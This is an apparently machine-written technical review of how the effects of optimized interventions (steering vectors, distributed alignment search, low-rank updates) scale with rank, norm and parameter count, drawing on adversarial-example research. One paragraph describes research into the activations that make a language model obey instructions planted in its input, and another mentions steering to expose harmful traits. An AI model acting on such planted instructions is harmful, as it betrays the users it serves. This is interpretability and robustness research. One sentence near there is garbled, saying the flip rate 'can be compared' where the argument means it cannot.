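# How the effect of an optimized intervention grows with its rank, its norm and its number of trainable parameters

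## Optimized interventions and the three quantities that limit them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate results. To learn which of these matter for a behaviour, researchers often overwrite one and see how the output changes. In an optimized intervention, a training procedure chooses the change. It starts from an arbitrary change to the network's internal values or weights, adjusts it step by step to move the output towards a result the researcher specified, and stops when further steps bring little improvement. Interpretability researchers use optimized interventions to find the part of a network that carries some piece of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. Others use them for steering, which means making a language model write differently without retraining it.

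A search with enough freedom will produce the wanted output whether or not the network ordinarily uses the part it found, so an effect is hard to interpret without knowing how much freedom the search had. Three quantities limit that freedom: the dimension of the subspace in which the change may lie (its rank), the length of the change (its norm), and the number of trainable parameters. Each can be treated as a dose, with the effect plotted against it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026), which studies transformers that learn prediction from synthetic datasets, uses the term dose-response for such a plot. Its experiment replaces k directions of an internal vector, with k doubling from 1 to 128, and compares the directions most correlated with a signal's frequency against the least correlated ones and random ones. In one of the networks the vectors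 have 128 numbers, so at k = 128 all three choices cover the whole space and the curves must meet.

### Activations and gradients

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it holds an activation h, a vector of d numbers, where d is called the width. Each layer computes a result from the activations and adds it to them. Everything the input contributes to the answer passes through the activations of every layer, at one or more positions. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studies Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the worked examples below use that width.

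Take some measure of the output, F. Its gradient g at an activation is a vector of d slopes, one for each number in h, giving the rate at which F rises as that number rises. For a small perturbation δ,

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + gᵀδ,

where gᵀδ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Treating the output this way, as a linear function of the perturbation, is what "to first order" means. The approximation wears off as δ grows, because the slopes themselves change, so a search recomputes the gradient after every step. The chain rule also gives slopes for anything from which δ derives, such as a scale factor or the entries of a matrix. This is how one training procedure can serve very different interventions.

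### Three families of intervention

The simplest intervention is an additive perturbation, or steering vector, which replaces h with h + δ, using the same δ for every input. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), a benchmark of ways to control two Gemma-2 models, writes the result as h + αw, where w is a direction and α is a strength. Some of its directions are computed without optimizing for an effect. One is the mean activation on texts that express a concept minus the mean on texts that do not. Its supervised steering vector, by contrast, has d trainable parameters, which gradient descent adjusts so that the model assigns more probability to responses expressing the concept.

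A subspace interchange needs two inputs, a base and a source. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark built from grammatical sentence pairs, use "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The model runs on both, giving activations h_b and h_s at the same place. Then it runs on the base again with h_b replaced by

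h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

Here P is a d × k matrix with orthonormal columns. Multiplying by PPᵀ projects the difference onto the k-dimensional subspace spanned by those columns. If a single direction at "author" encodes grammatical number, swapping only the component along that direction should make "are" more likely. Unlike a steering vector, the change varies from pair to pair because its size depends on how far apart the two activations are. When k = d, PPᵀ is the identity, so the formula returns h_s whatever P is. This is whole-state patching, which involves no learning and is therefore a natural reference for methods that do.

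Distributed alignment search, or DAS, is the usual way to learn P. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, begin with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network implements. In one of their tasks the network sees four objects and must decide whether the first two match each other in the same way as the last two do, and the hypothesis is that it first works out "do the first two match?" as a separate variable. For any base and source, the hypothetical algorithm then fixes what the answer ought to become if that variable took its value from the source. Training runs as follows:

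1. Rotate both activations with a d × d orthogonal matrix.
2. Overwrite k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's output and the answer the algorithm prescribes (a loss that falls as the prescribed answer becomes more probable).
5. Adjust the rotation to lower the loss, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat.

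In standard DAS, the experimenter sets k by hand. Boundless DAS, the version that Wu and colleagues applied to Alpaca, makes k trainable too. A soft mask over the rotated coordinates hardens during training until each coordinate is either included or excluded. Arora and colleagues fixed k at one, trained each direction on 400 sentence pairs and scored it on 100 others.

The third family changes weights. A layer multiplies incoming vectors by matrices, and a low-rank update replaces an m × n matrix W with W + BA, where B is m × r, A is r × n, and r is small. This method is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and *AXBENCH* includes it as a fine-tuning baseline. For an incoming vector x, the update adds B(Ax), which is a sum of the r columns of B weighted by the r numbers in Ax. With r = 1, the update resembles a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

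### What the search maximizes and how to measure the effect

Suppose an intervention is meant to change a model's answer from "is" to "are". The default measure of effect size here is the change in log odds, which has no upper limit. The log odds are the logit of the target answer minus the logit of the original one. If the model gave "is" twenty times the probability of "are" and the intervention reverses the ratio, the log odds increase by 2 × ln 20, about 6.

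A search seldom maximizes exactly this number. DAS with cross-entropy raises the probability of the target answer, and lowering the original answer helps only to the extent that it still has probability to lose. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports a case where this matters. In one group of grammatical tasks, the original answer was always "ever", to which the models gave a median probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering "ever" further made up 79 to 95% of the largest log-odds effect that any single direction could produce, but a much smaller part of what DAS gained. So a curve can lie below what its dose allows simply because the training objective differs from the plotted measure.

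Accuracy is the other common measure. Geiger and colleagues report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the hypothetical algorithm prescribes. With two possible answers, an intervention counts as correct if the log odds of that output are above zero afterward.

A threshold of that kind distorts a dose-response curve. If every pair starts at log odds of −4 and each unit of dose adds 1, the log odds rise in a straight line, but accuracy stays at zero up to a dose of 4, then jumps to 100% and stays there. Doses of 5 and 50 therefore give the same accuracy. If the starting points vary between pairs, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve instead, and its slope depends on the spread of the starting points as well as the effect of the dose. Saturation at 100% is common in practice. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 1,103 combinations of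 model and task in which a DAS direction, applied just before the output, moved the log odds further than replacing the entire input did. In 317 of them, DAS and whole-state patching both scored 100%, so accuracy did not show the difference.

Many papers instead report a share of a performance gap, which is the improvement due to the intervention divided by the improvement that would close the gap. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) gives an example from a model of width 4,096 that has to infer a relation from examples in its prompt. Accuracy was 40.0% without intervention. Patching the whole activation raised it to 65.5%, closing 98.1% of the gap. Patching a 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap, and patching the other 4,023 dimensions left accuracy unchanged. When performance is measured as accuracy, accuracy's threshold also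 affects the share of the gap. This share also differs from a share of the performance. If a model scores 36% before any intervention and its fine-tuned version scores 100%, the model already has 36% of the fine-tuned performance but has closed none of the gap.

A steered model that mentions the concept in every sentence may have stopped making sense. *AXBENCH* uses a judge model to score the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2 each, then takes the harmonic mean, which is close to zero if any of the three scores is. This combined score can fall at high doses even while the raw push towards the concept keeps growing.

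### Rank, norm budget and parameter count

The rank k is the dimension of the subspace in which an intervention may act, or of the subspace searched to find it. By convention, which one applies depends on how the subspace is set. If the experimenter fixes a k-dimensional subspace beforehand and the search can return any vector in it, the rank is k, even though that vector spans only one dimension. If the search determines the subspace itself, the rank is the dimension of that subspace. A freely trained steering vector therefore counts as rank one, although the search covered all d dimensions.

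The norm budget ε is the largest length the perturbation δ may have, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A search under a budget keeps ‖δ‖ ≤ ε at every step. *AXBENCH* uses a similar, but not identical, approach. Most of its directions have unit length and are multiplied by a separate strength after training. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions and scored it on the other half. They did not constrain the supervised steering vector to unit length because it steered poorly with that constraint.

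An interchange usually has no ε to set. The projected difference PPᵀ(h_s − h_b) cannot be longer than h_s − h_b, so the maximum length of the change depends on the pair of inputs. A weight update changes the activation by BAx. The length of that change depends on the incoming vector x, so limiting the size of the matrices limits it only indirectly.

The number of trainable parameters, p, is how many numbers the search may adjust. The table shows how much p and rank can differ at d = 4,096, though people often treat them as interchangeable. The weight matrix in the last row has m = n = 4,096.

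| Intervention | Rank | Numbers free to vary | Value at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction, learned scale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned direction (steering vector) | 1 | d | 4,096 |
| k learned coefficients in a fixed random basis | k | k | 16 for k = 16 |
| Learned rank-k subspace | k | k(d − k) | 4,095 for k = 1; 65,280 for k = 16 |
| Rank-r update of an m × n matrix | r | r(m + n) | 8,192 for r = 1; 131,072 for r = 16 |

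A rank-one intervention can thus have one trainable parameter or eight thousand. A learned direction is a single line through the space, but specifying it takes about 4,096 numbers, which a search can exploit. At rank 16, there are 16 parameters when the basis is fixed and 65,280 when the search chooses the subspace.

The expression k(d − k) counts the degrees of freedom in P. The matrix has dk entries. Requiring its columns to be orthonormal removes k(k + 1)/2 degrees of freedom, and another k(k − 1)/2 make no difference because rotating the columns within their own subspace leaves PPᵀ unchanged. This leaves dk − k², which equals k(d − k). The count rises with rank to about 4.2 million at k = 2,048, then falls to zero at k = 4,096, where the interchange patches the whole state and there is nothing left to learn.

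A program can store far more numbers than an intervention has degrees of freedom. For Alpaca, Wu and colleagues trained a full 4,096 × 4,096 rotation matrix, which they count as 16.8 million parameters. In their successful runs, each variable of the hypothetical algorithm occupied 5 to 10% of the space, or roughly 205 to 410 dimensions. Choosing one subspace of that size takes between 0.8 and 1.5 million degrees of freedom, so the stored count is 11 to 21 times larger than the choice requires. The r(m + n) parameters of a weight update also exceed its degrees of freedom, but only by r², which is negligible when r is small.

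These counts don't include the choices a researcher makes around the training. Arora and colleagues train a direction at every layer and every region of the sentence, and their summary score uses the best region in each layer. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three training runs. Picking the best of several results is a much smaller search than gradient descent over thousands of numbers, but it also pushes the reported effect up.

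### Overfitting and inflated effects

An effect that owes too much to the search can go wrong in two ways that call for different tests.

Overfitting means that the effect is larger on the training examples than on held-out ones. To test how much their method could exploit accidental structure, Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a LLaMA-7B model with random weights, which had the same architecture as Alpaca and scored close to zero on the task. The subspaces they found reached interchange accuracies of up to 69%, only slightly above the 66% that always giving the most frequent answer would have scored. Accuracy fell to 0% when they changed the instructions, added context, changed the answer format or moved the learned subspace to another random network. The changed prompts are a harsher test than new examples of the same kind, but an effect that disappears away from the examples that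 produced it is consistent with overfitting.

An inflated effect is a learned effect larger than that of whole-state patching at the same place, and it can persist on held-out examples. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate it with Qwen2.5-0.5B reading a short movie review that ends in "This movie is". They express effects as multiples of T, the change in log odds when the whole input switches from a positive to a negative review or back. At the review's second sentiment word ("cherished", in one version), in layer 10, replacing the entire activation moved the answer by 0.09 T. Replacing only the part along one DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T. Both figures are averages over 100 test pairs that played no part in the training, so held-out data raise no alarm here. The direction generalizes perfectly well. What it produces is still more than nine times what the network passes on from that place when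 it receives everything the other input put there. (A part can outdo the whole when the remaining parts push the answer back.)

Both problems raise the question of how much effect the search would have found anyway. The most common way to estimate this is to test a random subspace, which works well for some methods. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copies activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model along the 16 directions in which the two differ most, and recovers about 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned performance. A random subspace of the same rank leaves accuracy at the base model's 36 to 37%. This is a fair baseline because the 16 directions come from a matrix decomposition of the activations, not from training on the effect. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) patches between a model before and after reinforcement learning. A subspace associated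 with thinking closes 75% of the gap, compared with 22% for the eight directions of greatest variance and −3% for a random subspace.

A random subspace is a weak control for a trained one because it matches the rank but involves no search. When Wu and colleagues replaced the trained rotation in Alpaca with a random one, accuracy at one well-placed site dropped from 0.83 to 0.53, close to the floor of about 0.50 for that hypothesis. This rules out the idea that any subspace would have worked, but it does not show what the same training would have achieved with no mechanism to find. Their run on the random network was meant to test that.

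Geiger and colleagues had already tried DAS on random networks of several sizes. With an input of 16 numbers and a small hidden layer, training could not raise accuracy above chance, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. The effect a search finds without a real mechanism therefore depends on the network's width, so one cannot subtract a fixed constant to correct for it. DAS's success in eliciting arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give" suggests that this effect can be substantial even at rank one. Measuring it requires repeating the search at each dose in a setting with no real mechanism, which produces the null curve.

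## How dimension and norm trade off when a perturbation is optimized

For an additive perturbation, much of the null curve can be derived from geometry without any training. Suppose the perturbation must lie in a random k-dimensional subspace and have norm at most ε. As long as the output responds linearly, the perturbation's largest possible effect grows in proportion to ε, but only with the square root of k.

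### The first-order law

The first-order effect of a perturbation δ is gᵀδ, which equals ‖g‖‖δ‖ times the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and δ. With all d dimensions available, the best δ points along g and uses the whole norm budget ε, so its effect is ε‖g‖. We call this the full effect.

If δ is restricted to the subspace spanned by the orthonormal columns of a d × k matrix P, it can be written as Pc, where c is a vector of k coefficients with the same norm as δ. Its effect is gᵀPc = (Pᵀg)ᵀc, so this is the original problem in k dimensions with Pᵀg in place of g. The largest effect is therefore ε‖Pᵀg‖, which depends only on the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace.

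For a random subspace, symmetry gives the length of that part. Fixing the gradient and drawing the subspace at random amounts to fixing the subspace, say as the first k coordinates, and drawing the gradient's direction at random. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. No coordinate is special, so each averages 1/d, and the first k together average k/d. The part of the gradient inside the subspace therefore has a length of about ‖g‖√(k/d), and the best perturbation there has an effect of about

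ε‖g‖√(k/d).

A random direction is as likely to lower F as to raise it, and the size of its effect is typically ε‖g‖/√d. The table applies the law to a width of 4,096. Its last column is for a different kind of search, which the next part explains.

| Dimensions searched, k | Share of the full effect | Norm that restores the full effect | Random directions to try for an equal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
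| 1 | 1/64 | 64ε | about 4 |
| 10 | about 1/20 | about 20ε | about 1,000 |
| 64 | 1/8 | 8ε | about 10¹⁵ |
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 2ε | more than 10²⁵⁰ |

Doubling the norm of an optimized perturbation increases its effect as much as quadrupling the dimension of the random subspace it is optimized in. Finding half the full effect in a random subspace with a quarter of the dimensions, at the same norm, is therefore expected from geometry alone.

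These shares are averages, and at low k individual subspaces differ a lot. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves that a random k-dimensional subspace captures at least √(k/d) − t of the gradient's length with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²d/2). With d = 4,096, k = 64 and t = 0.05, that guarantees 7.5% of the gradient's length in almost 99% of draws, against a typical 12.5%. At k = 1 the bound guarantees nothing, because t must be below 1/64 for the guaranteed length to be positive, and the lower bound on the probability is then negative. About one random direction in twelve captures less than a tenth of the typical 1/64. A dose-response curve that starts at rank one therefore needs many random subspaces per point.

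The derivation doesn't depend on how the network uses the subspace. Any output measure that varies smoothly with an activation has a gradient there, and a random subspace contains a proportionate share of that gradient whether or not it has a role in the computation. So an effect that follows the law is not evidence of a mechanism. An effect well above the law's prediction shows that the subspace aligns with the gradient better than expected by chance, but this is only initial evidence of a mechanism.

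The square root applies only when the perturbation is optimized within the subspace. An interchange in a random subspace changes the activation by PPᵀ(h_s − h_b). Averaged over random subspaces, PPᵀ is k/d times the identity, so the expected first-order effect is k/d of the whole-state effect. At k = 64 this is 1/64, whereas an optimized perturbation reaches 1/8 of its maximum over the whole space. Using the interchange as a control for the optimized perturbation would therefore understate the effect that optimization can achieve in a random subspace by a factor of eight.

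### Sampling instead of following the gradient

A search can also work without gradients, by drawing random directions of length ε, measuring the effect of each and keeping the best. To first order, the effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ε‖g‖/√d. The best of 1,000 draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while gradient search in k dimensions reaches √k standard deviations. Since 3.2² is about 10, a thousand draws do about as well as gradient search in ten dimensions, which gives about 5% of the full effect at a width of 4,096. Further sampling helps very little, because the largest effect among N draws grows only like √(2 ln N).

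Keeping only the best single direction also discards most of the information in the measurements. If the 1,000 directions are orthogonal, their measured effects are the gradient's coordinates in the subspace they span. Adding the directions, each weighted by its effect, therefore gives the best direction in that subspace. Rescaled to length ε, this sum has √(1,000/4,096), or 49%, of the full effect, about ten times as much as that single direction.

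Evolution strategies, a family of training methods that need no gradients, combine samples in this way. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used one to fine-tune the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct on small Sudoku and arithmetic puzzles, with only 30 random perturbations per step. For a linear reward, they show that the combined update moves a distance α along the gradient and about α√((d−1)/N) sideways, where α is the step size and N the number of samples. When N is much smaller than d, the cosine between the update and the gradient is close to √(N/d), which is the dimension law with samples in place of dimensions. When they kept only the best of the 30 perturbations and scaled it down to the size of a normal update, the model still improved, but less than with the weighted sum. This agrees with the linear case, where the best of 30 samples lies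 about 2.0 standard deviations up the gradient and the weighted sum, scaled to the same length, lies about √30 ≈ 5.5 up.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) searches a small space built from directions already known to lower the loss, because in a space of billions of weights almost every random perturbation is nearly at right angles to the useful direction.

One recent result seems to contradict the analysis above. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 copies of each language model, each with randomly perturbed weights. They scored every copy on a small set of examples, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. On mathematics, programming and other tasks, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods given the same training compute. Yet by the estimate above, choosing the best of 5,000 random perturbations gains only about as much as optimizing over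 14 of the model's billions of dimensions.

The norm is part of the explanation. Gan and Isola add noise of a fixed size σ to each weight, so the whole perturbation has a norm of about σ√d. Substituting this for ε gives a typical first-order effect of σ‖g‖ for a random direction, whatever the dimension, because the growth in the norm cancels the 1/√d factor. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* and found that voting explains much of the rest. On a set of competition mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 63.3%, and a vote among the best 50 of 1,000 weight perturbations scored 74.7%. With the same numbers of candidates and voters, adding a fixed random bias to the logits instead of perturbing the weights scored 81.3%. A vote over ordinary samples from the unmodified model scored 77.7%. An ensemble's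 accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how large an effect any one perturbation had.

### Tests on image classifiers

The law comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. In that research, the perturbation changes an image rather than an activation, and d is the number of pixel values.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) fixes the effect, a change of label, and looks for the shortest perturbation that produces it. If the best effect at a given norm shrinks as √(k/d), the norm required must grow as √(d/k). The paper proves this for linear classifiers and tests it on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each network and a new random subspace for each image. The average ratio of measured to predicted norm was between 1.00 and 1.10 in every network, even with only 1/100 of the dimensions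 available. In the smallest case, handwritten digits with about eight dimensions available, the ratio varied widely between images (a standard deviation of 0.34), as expected at such a low k. The paper also shows a photograph of a cauliflower that a network classifies as an artichoke after a change within ten random dimensions. This change is much harder to see than random noise that causes the same mistake, because its norm can be smaller by a factor of about √10, or roughly three.

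Fawzi and colleagues did not vary the norm and the dimension together. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, did, on three classifiers of increasing size: a small convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixel values), a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures, 3,072 values) and a ResNet50 for ImageNet (photographs, 150,528 values). For each image they drew a random subspace, in most experiments by picking k of the pixel values. They then ran projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

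1. Start from a perturbation of zero.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss within the subspace, normalize it, and take a step that raises the loss.
3. If the perturbation is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε.
4. Clip any pixel value that has left the valid range, and repeat, for 16 steps in all.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments combined 32 budgets with 32 dimensions and attacked the whole validation set. The ImageNet experiments used eight budgets, eight dimensions and 10,000 images. Success is measured by the classifier's error on the altered images, including images it already got wrong. Since the ResNet50 has an accuracy of about 73%, its error curves start near 27% rather than zero.

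The curves for different dimensions had the same shape, stretched horizontally. When the budget was the Euclidean norm, plotting success against ε√(k/d) instead of ε made them almost coincide on all three datasets. This is stronger confirmation than a good fit at one budget, because it shows that dimension and norm can be combined into a single variable. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the experiment on MNIST with uniformly random subspaces instead of random sets of pixels and got a similar result.

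They also measured the perturbation with other norms, and the exponent changed as the linear model predicts. If the norm is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), so that p = 2 is ordinary length, the curves align when plotted against ε(k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The case p = ∞ limits the largest change to any single pixel value. Each coordinate can then change by ε regardless of the others and contributes ε|gᵢ|, so k random coordinates out of d give k/d of the total, and doubling the norm has only the same effect as doubling the dimension. Under ordinary length, the coordinates share a single limit, which produces the square root.

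At p = 1 the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. The best linear attack puts all of it on the one coordinate with the steepest slope, so extra dimensions help only if they include a steeper one. The formula gives an exponent of zero, which means dimension should not matter. On MNIST that was roughly true when k was a large fraction of d, but not at low k. Godfrey and colleagues tried a correction based on how large the maximum of k random slopes should be. It worked better for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success declined at the highest budgets. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best attack cannot have become weaker, and the search probably failed to find it. The p = 1 results are therefore weak evidence for or against the law.

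Godfrey and colleagues also report that success dropped markedly only once the subspace held less than about 10% of the dimensions. Success counts only label flips, so it can hide a gradual loss that log odds would show from the first dimension removed. Under the law, a subspace with 10% of the dimensions retains 32% of the full effect for ordinary length and 10% for the largest-change norm. Whether that is enough to flip a label depends on ε and on how far the images lie from the decision boundary.

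### Steps too small to use the budget

The budget ε is an upper limit on a perturbation's norm, and a search may never reach it. Godfrey and colleagues found that some standard step sizes left the perturbation well short of ε, so its actual norm was smaller than the budget plotted on the axis. For example, sixteen steps of length 0.01 can move a perturbation by at most 0.16. If an experimenter plots the effect of such a search for budgets from 0.1 to 1, the curve goes flat at 0.16, which looks just like saturation of the network.

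To fix this, they scaled the step size with the budget ε. For ordinary length (the L2 norm), they treated the steps as a random walk, which travels about √T step lengths in T steps, and chose a step size of 2ε/√T, which is half the budget at 16 steps. For the largest-change norm (L∞), their step size also depends slightly on the dimension.

The confound can also change the exponent if the search does not normalize the gradient and stops well before it reaches the norm budget. After T steps of size η, the search has moved to ηT·PPᵀg, and its effect is ηT‖Pᵀg‖², which is proportional to k/d rather than √(k/d). The effect is smaller in a small subspace both because the subspace captures less of the gradient and because the search therefore moves a shorter distance. A quadratic model without a norm budget leads to the same exponent. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) analyses trained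 steering vectors in such a model, where the best vector in a subspace is a projection of the unconstrained optimum. If the model weights all directions equally, the improvement available in a random subspace averages k/d of that available in the full space. When an experiment finds a slope of 1 instead of ½ on logarithmic axes, the norm budget may not have constrained the search, and reporting the final length ‖δ‖ beside ε would show whether it did.

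### Where the law should fail

Curvature is the most obvious problem, and it is worse in small subspaces. To move a distance s along the gradient, a perturbation in a random k-dimensional subspace must travel about s√(d/k), mostly perpendicular to the gradient. A surface with curvature κ bends away by about κL²/2 over a distance L, which is κs²(d/k)/2 here. The error relative to s therefore grows in proportion to d/k. It is 64 times as large at k = 64 as in the full space of 4,096 dimensions, and 4,096 times as large at k = 1.

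The formal guarantees also become more restrictive as k/d shrinks. For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues' theorem requires the curvature times the distance to the boundary to stay below a constant times k/d. Dohmatob and colleagues instead assume that the gradient changes at a limited rate, and for random subspaces the margin their guarantee can cover shrinks with k/d. These conditions are sufficient, and measurements in image networks suggest that real boundaries are flat enough for the law to hold even when k is well below a tenth of d.

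Dufour and colleagues measured how quickly linearity breaks down in a language model, though for random changes to weights. They perturbed OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, recorded which tokens changed, and checked how many of those changes a linear approximation of the logits reproduced. It reproduced 97.5% with noise of 0.00025 per weight, 89.7% at 0.001 (the scale of their experiments), 75.9% at 0.002 and 25.3% at 0.006. The decline occurred over a 24-fold increase in norm, which is less than the 32-fold increase that the first-order law requires to compensate for a drop from 1,024 dimensions to one.

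Perturbations can still be usefully compared with one another when curvature makes all of them harmful. In the puzzles that Dailey and colleagues studied, all 30 perturbed models did worse than the original model for long stretches of training, yet the combined update still improved it. High-dimensional random perturbations all have nearly the same length, so if curvature is similar in all directions, it reduces their performance by about the same amount and their ranking still reflects the slope. With the published settings, the combined update is about 11 times shorter than a single perturbation. If the loss from curvature grows with the square of the length, the update's loss is about 1/120 of a single perturbation's, while the update moves half as far along the gradient as a typical perturbation does.

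The curves of Godfrey and colleagues coincide even though error rates level off at 100%, because any function of ε√(k/d) gives the same value wherever ε√(k/d) is the same. Saturation or damage that depends on the perturbation's length would break this pattern. A low-dimensional search needs a longer perturbation for the same linear effect, so it runs into these length-dependent effects first. Measured norm curves for a language model would show how early that happens.

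The third exception matters most for interpretability, where subspaces are rarely random. For a single input, the gradient direction alone achieves the full effect. At a width of 4,096, this is 64 times the effect of a typical random direction, although both have rank one. The k in the law is the dimension of the space searched, which is d for a freely trained steering vector.

Dohmatob and colleagues work out how well one subspace can capture the gradients of many inputs. They use the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors of the covariance of gradient directions across inputs. If those eigenvectors' eigenvalues make up a share s of the total, the subspace captures √s of the gradient in the root-mean-square sense, compared with √(k/d) for a random subspace. For example, if ten eigenvectors account for 90% of the total, their theorem guarantees that the ten-dimensional subspace contains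 at least half of the gradient's length for at least 87% of inputs. At a width of 4,096, a random subspace would need 1,024 dimensions to do that. In their experiments on small networks, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and a perturbation along its eigenvector fooled the classifiers at a rate that rose quickly with the budget.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. To first order, the shortest perturbation that changes a label is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, and a classifier with C classes has only C such gradients. For ImageNet, this means at most 1,000 dimensions out of 150,528. But the gradients change from image to image, so the argument does not by itself show that one small subspace contains the perturbations for all images. Counting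 classes also gives no useful limit for language models, which usually have far more possible tokens than activation dimensions. However, the log odds between two answers still have a single gradient at each activation.

### Evidence from language models since 2025

The tests on image classifiers date from 2016 to 2023, and all perturb pixels. As of late 2026, no published test of √(k/d) on a language model's activations seems to exist. The closest experiments vary one element that such a test needs but leave out another.

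*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) looks for the activations that make a model obey instructions planted in its input. In a model of width 2,560, an intervention in an eight-dimensional subspace, computed from the principal components of the data, changed the model's behaviour in 85.7% of cases. A random eight-dimensional subspace with matched energy did so in 38.1%. Under the first-order law, a random subspace of that size would produce about 6% of the full effect, but this cannbe compared with the 38.1% because a flip rate cannot be converted into a share of the effect. The reported rates are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests a very small test set. The gap between the two rates supports the expectation that a well-chosen subspace beats a random one of equal rank, but testing whether the effect grows with the square root of k would require several values of k.

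*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) varies both dimension and norm, combining steering strengths from 0 to 2.5 with ranks from 4 to 256 and the full 4,096-dimensional space. However, it projects existing steering vectors onto the directions in which activations vary most, not onto random subspaces, and it does not re-optimize the perturbation within each subspace. Its curves depend on how much of a given vector remains after the projection.

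The missing experiment would take little compute. At one layer and token position, it would optimize perturbations in random subspaces of rank 1, 4, 16 and so on, under several norm budgets and with steps large enough to reach them. It would then plot the change in log odds against ε√(k/d). If the law holds, the curves for different ranks will coincide at small budgets. The low-rank curves should diverge first, because they need the largest norm to reach a given value of ε√(k/d). The norm at which they diverge would show how large a perturbation can be before the first-order approximation fails in that layer. Euclidean norm may be the wrong measure of size, since activations vary more in some directions than in others. Using their covariance to measure the budget would change which subspaces count as random.

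## Effect against norm in language models

Researchers usually plot effect against norm in a language model by multiplying one steering vector by a series of strengths and measuring the output at each. The curve tends to start nearly flat, rise, and level off. At still higher strengths, the model's text stops making sense.

### From no effect to broken text

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They computed each steering vector as a difference between mean activations, using 100 contrasting text samples, and tried strengths from −5 to 5. The table gives average scores for news summaries by their smallest Llama model.

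| Strength | Topic score | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 |
| −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 0 | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

In the positive direction, the effect grows faster than linearly up to a strength of 2. Raising the strength from 0 to 1 adds 0.28 to the sentiment score, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.59. The same steps add 0.02 and 0.09 to the topic score. At a strength of 5, topic scores fell because the text had degraded.

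Braun and colleagues also measured the quality of the summaries by comparing them with reference summaries. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, quality held steady for sentiment steering at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell beyond that range. With a toxicity vector, quality dropped substantially at strengths above 1, while toxicity itself appeared only from about 2. Larger models tolerated stronger steering, but across models, as the strength increased, the summaries first included invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events missing from the source, and then repeated words associated with the target.

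A simplified model explains much of this shape. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, assume that the logits depend linearly on the activation and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Let M(z) be the average log probability of token z after texts that express the concept, minus the average after texts that don't. Steering with strength α then turns the original probability p(z) into

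p(z | α) ∝ p(z) e^(αM(z)).

The log odds between any two tokens change linearly with α. A token's probability rises as long as its M(z) is above the average over the model's current predictions. That average rises with α, so most of the concept's tokens gain probability at first and lose it later, and the few with the highest M(z) end up with all of it. The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve.

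For small α, steering damages the model by raising its cross-entropy on its training data by α² times half the variance of M(z), averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss. Halving a small α therefore halves the gain in log odds but cuts the damage to a quarter, so moderate steering can do little damage relative to its effect.

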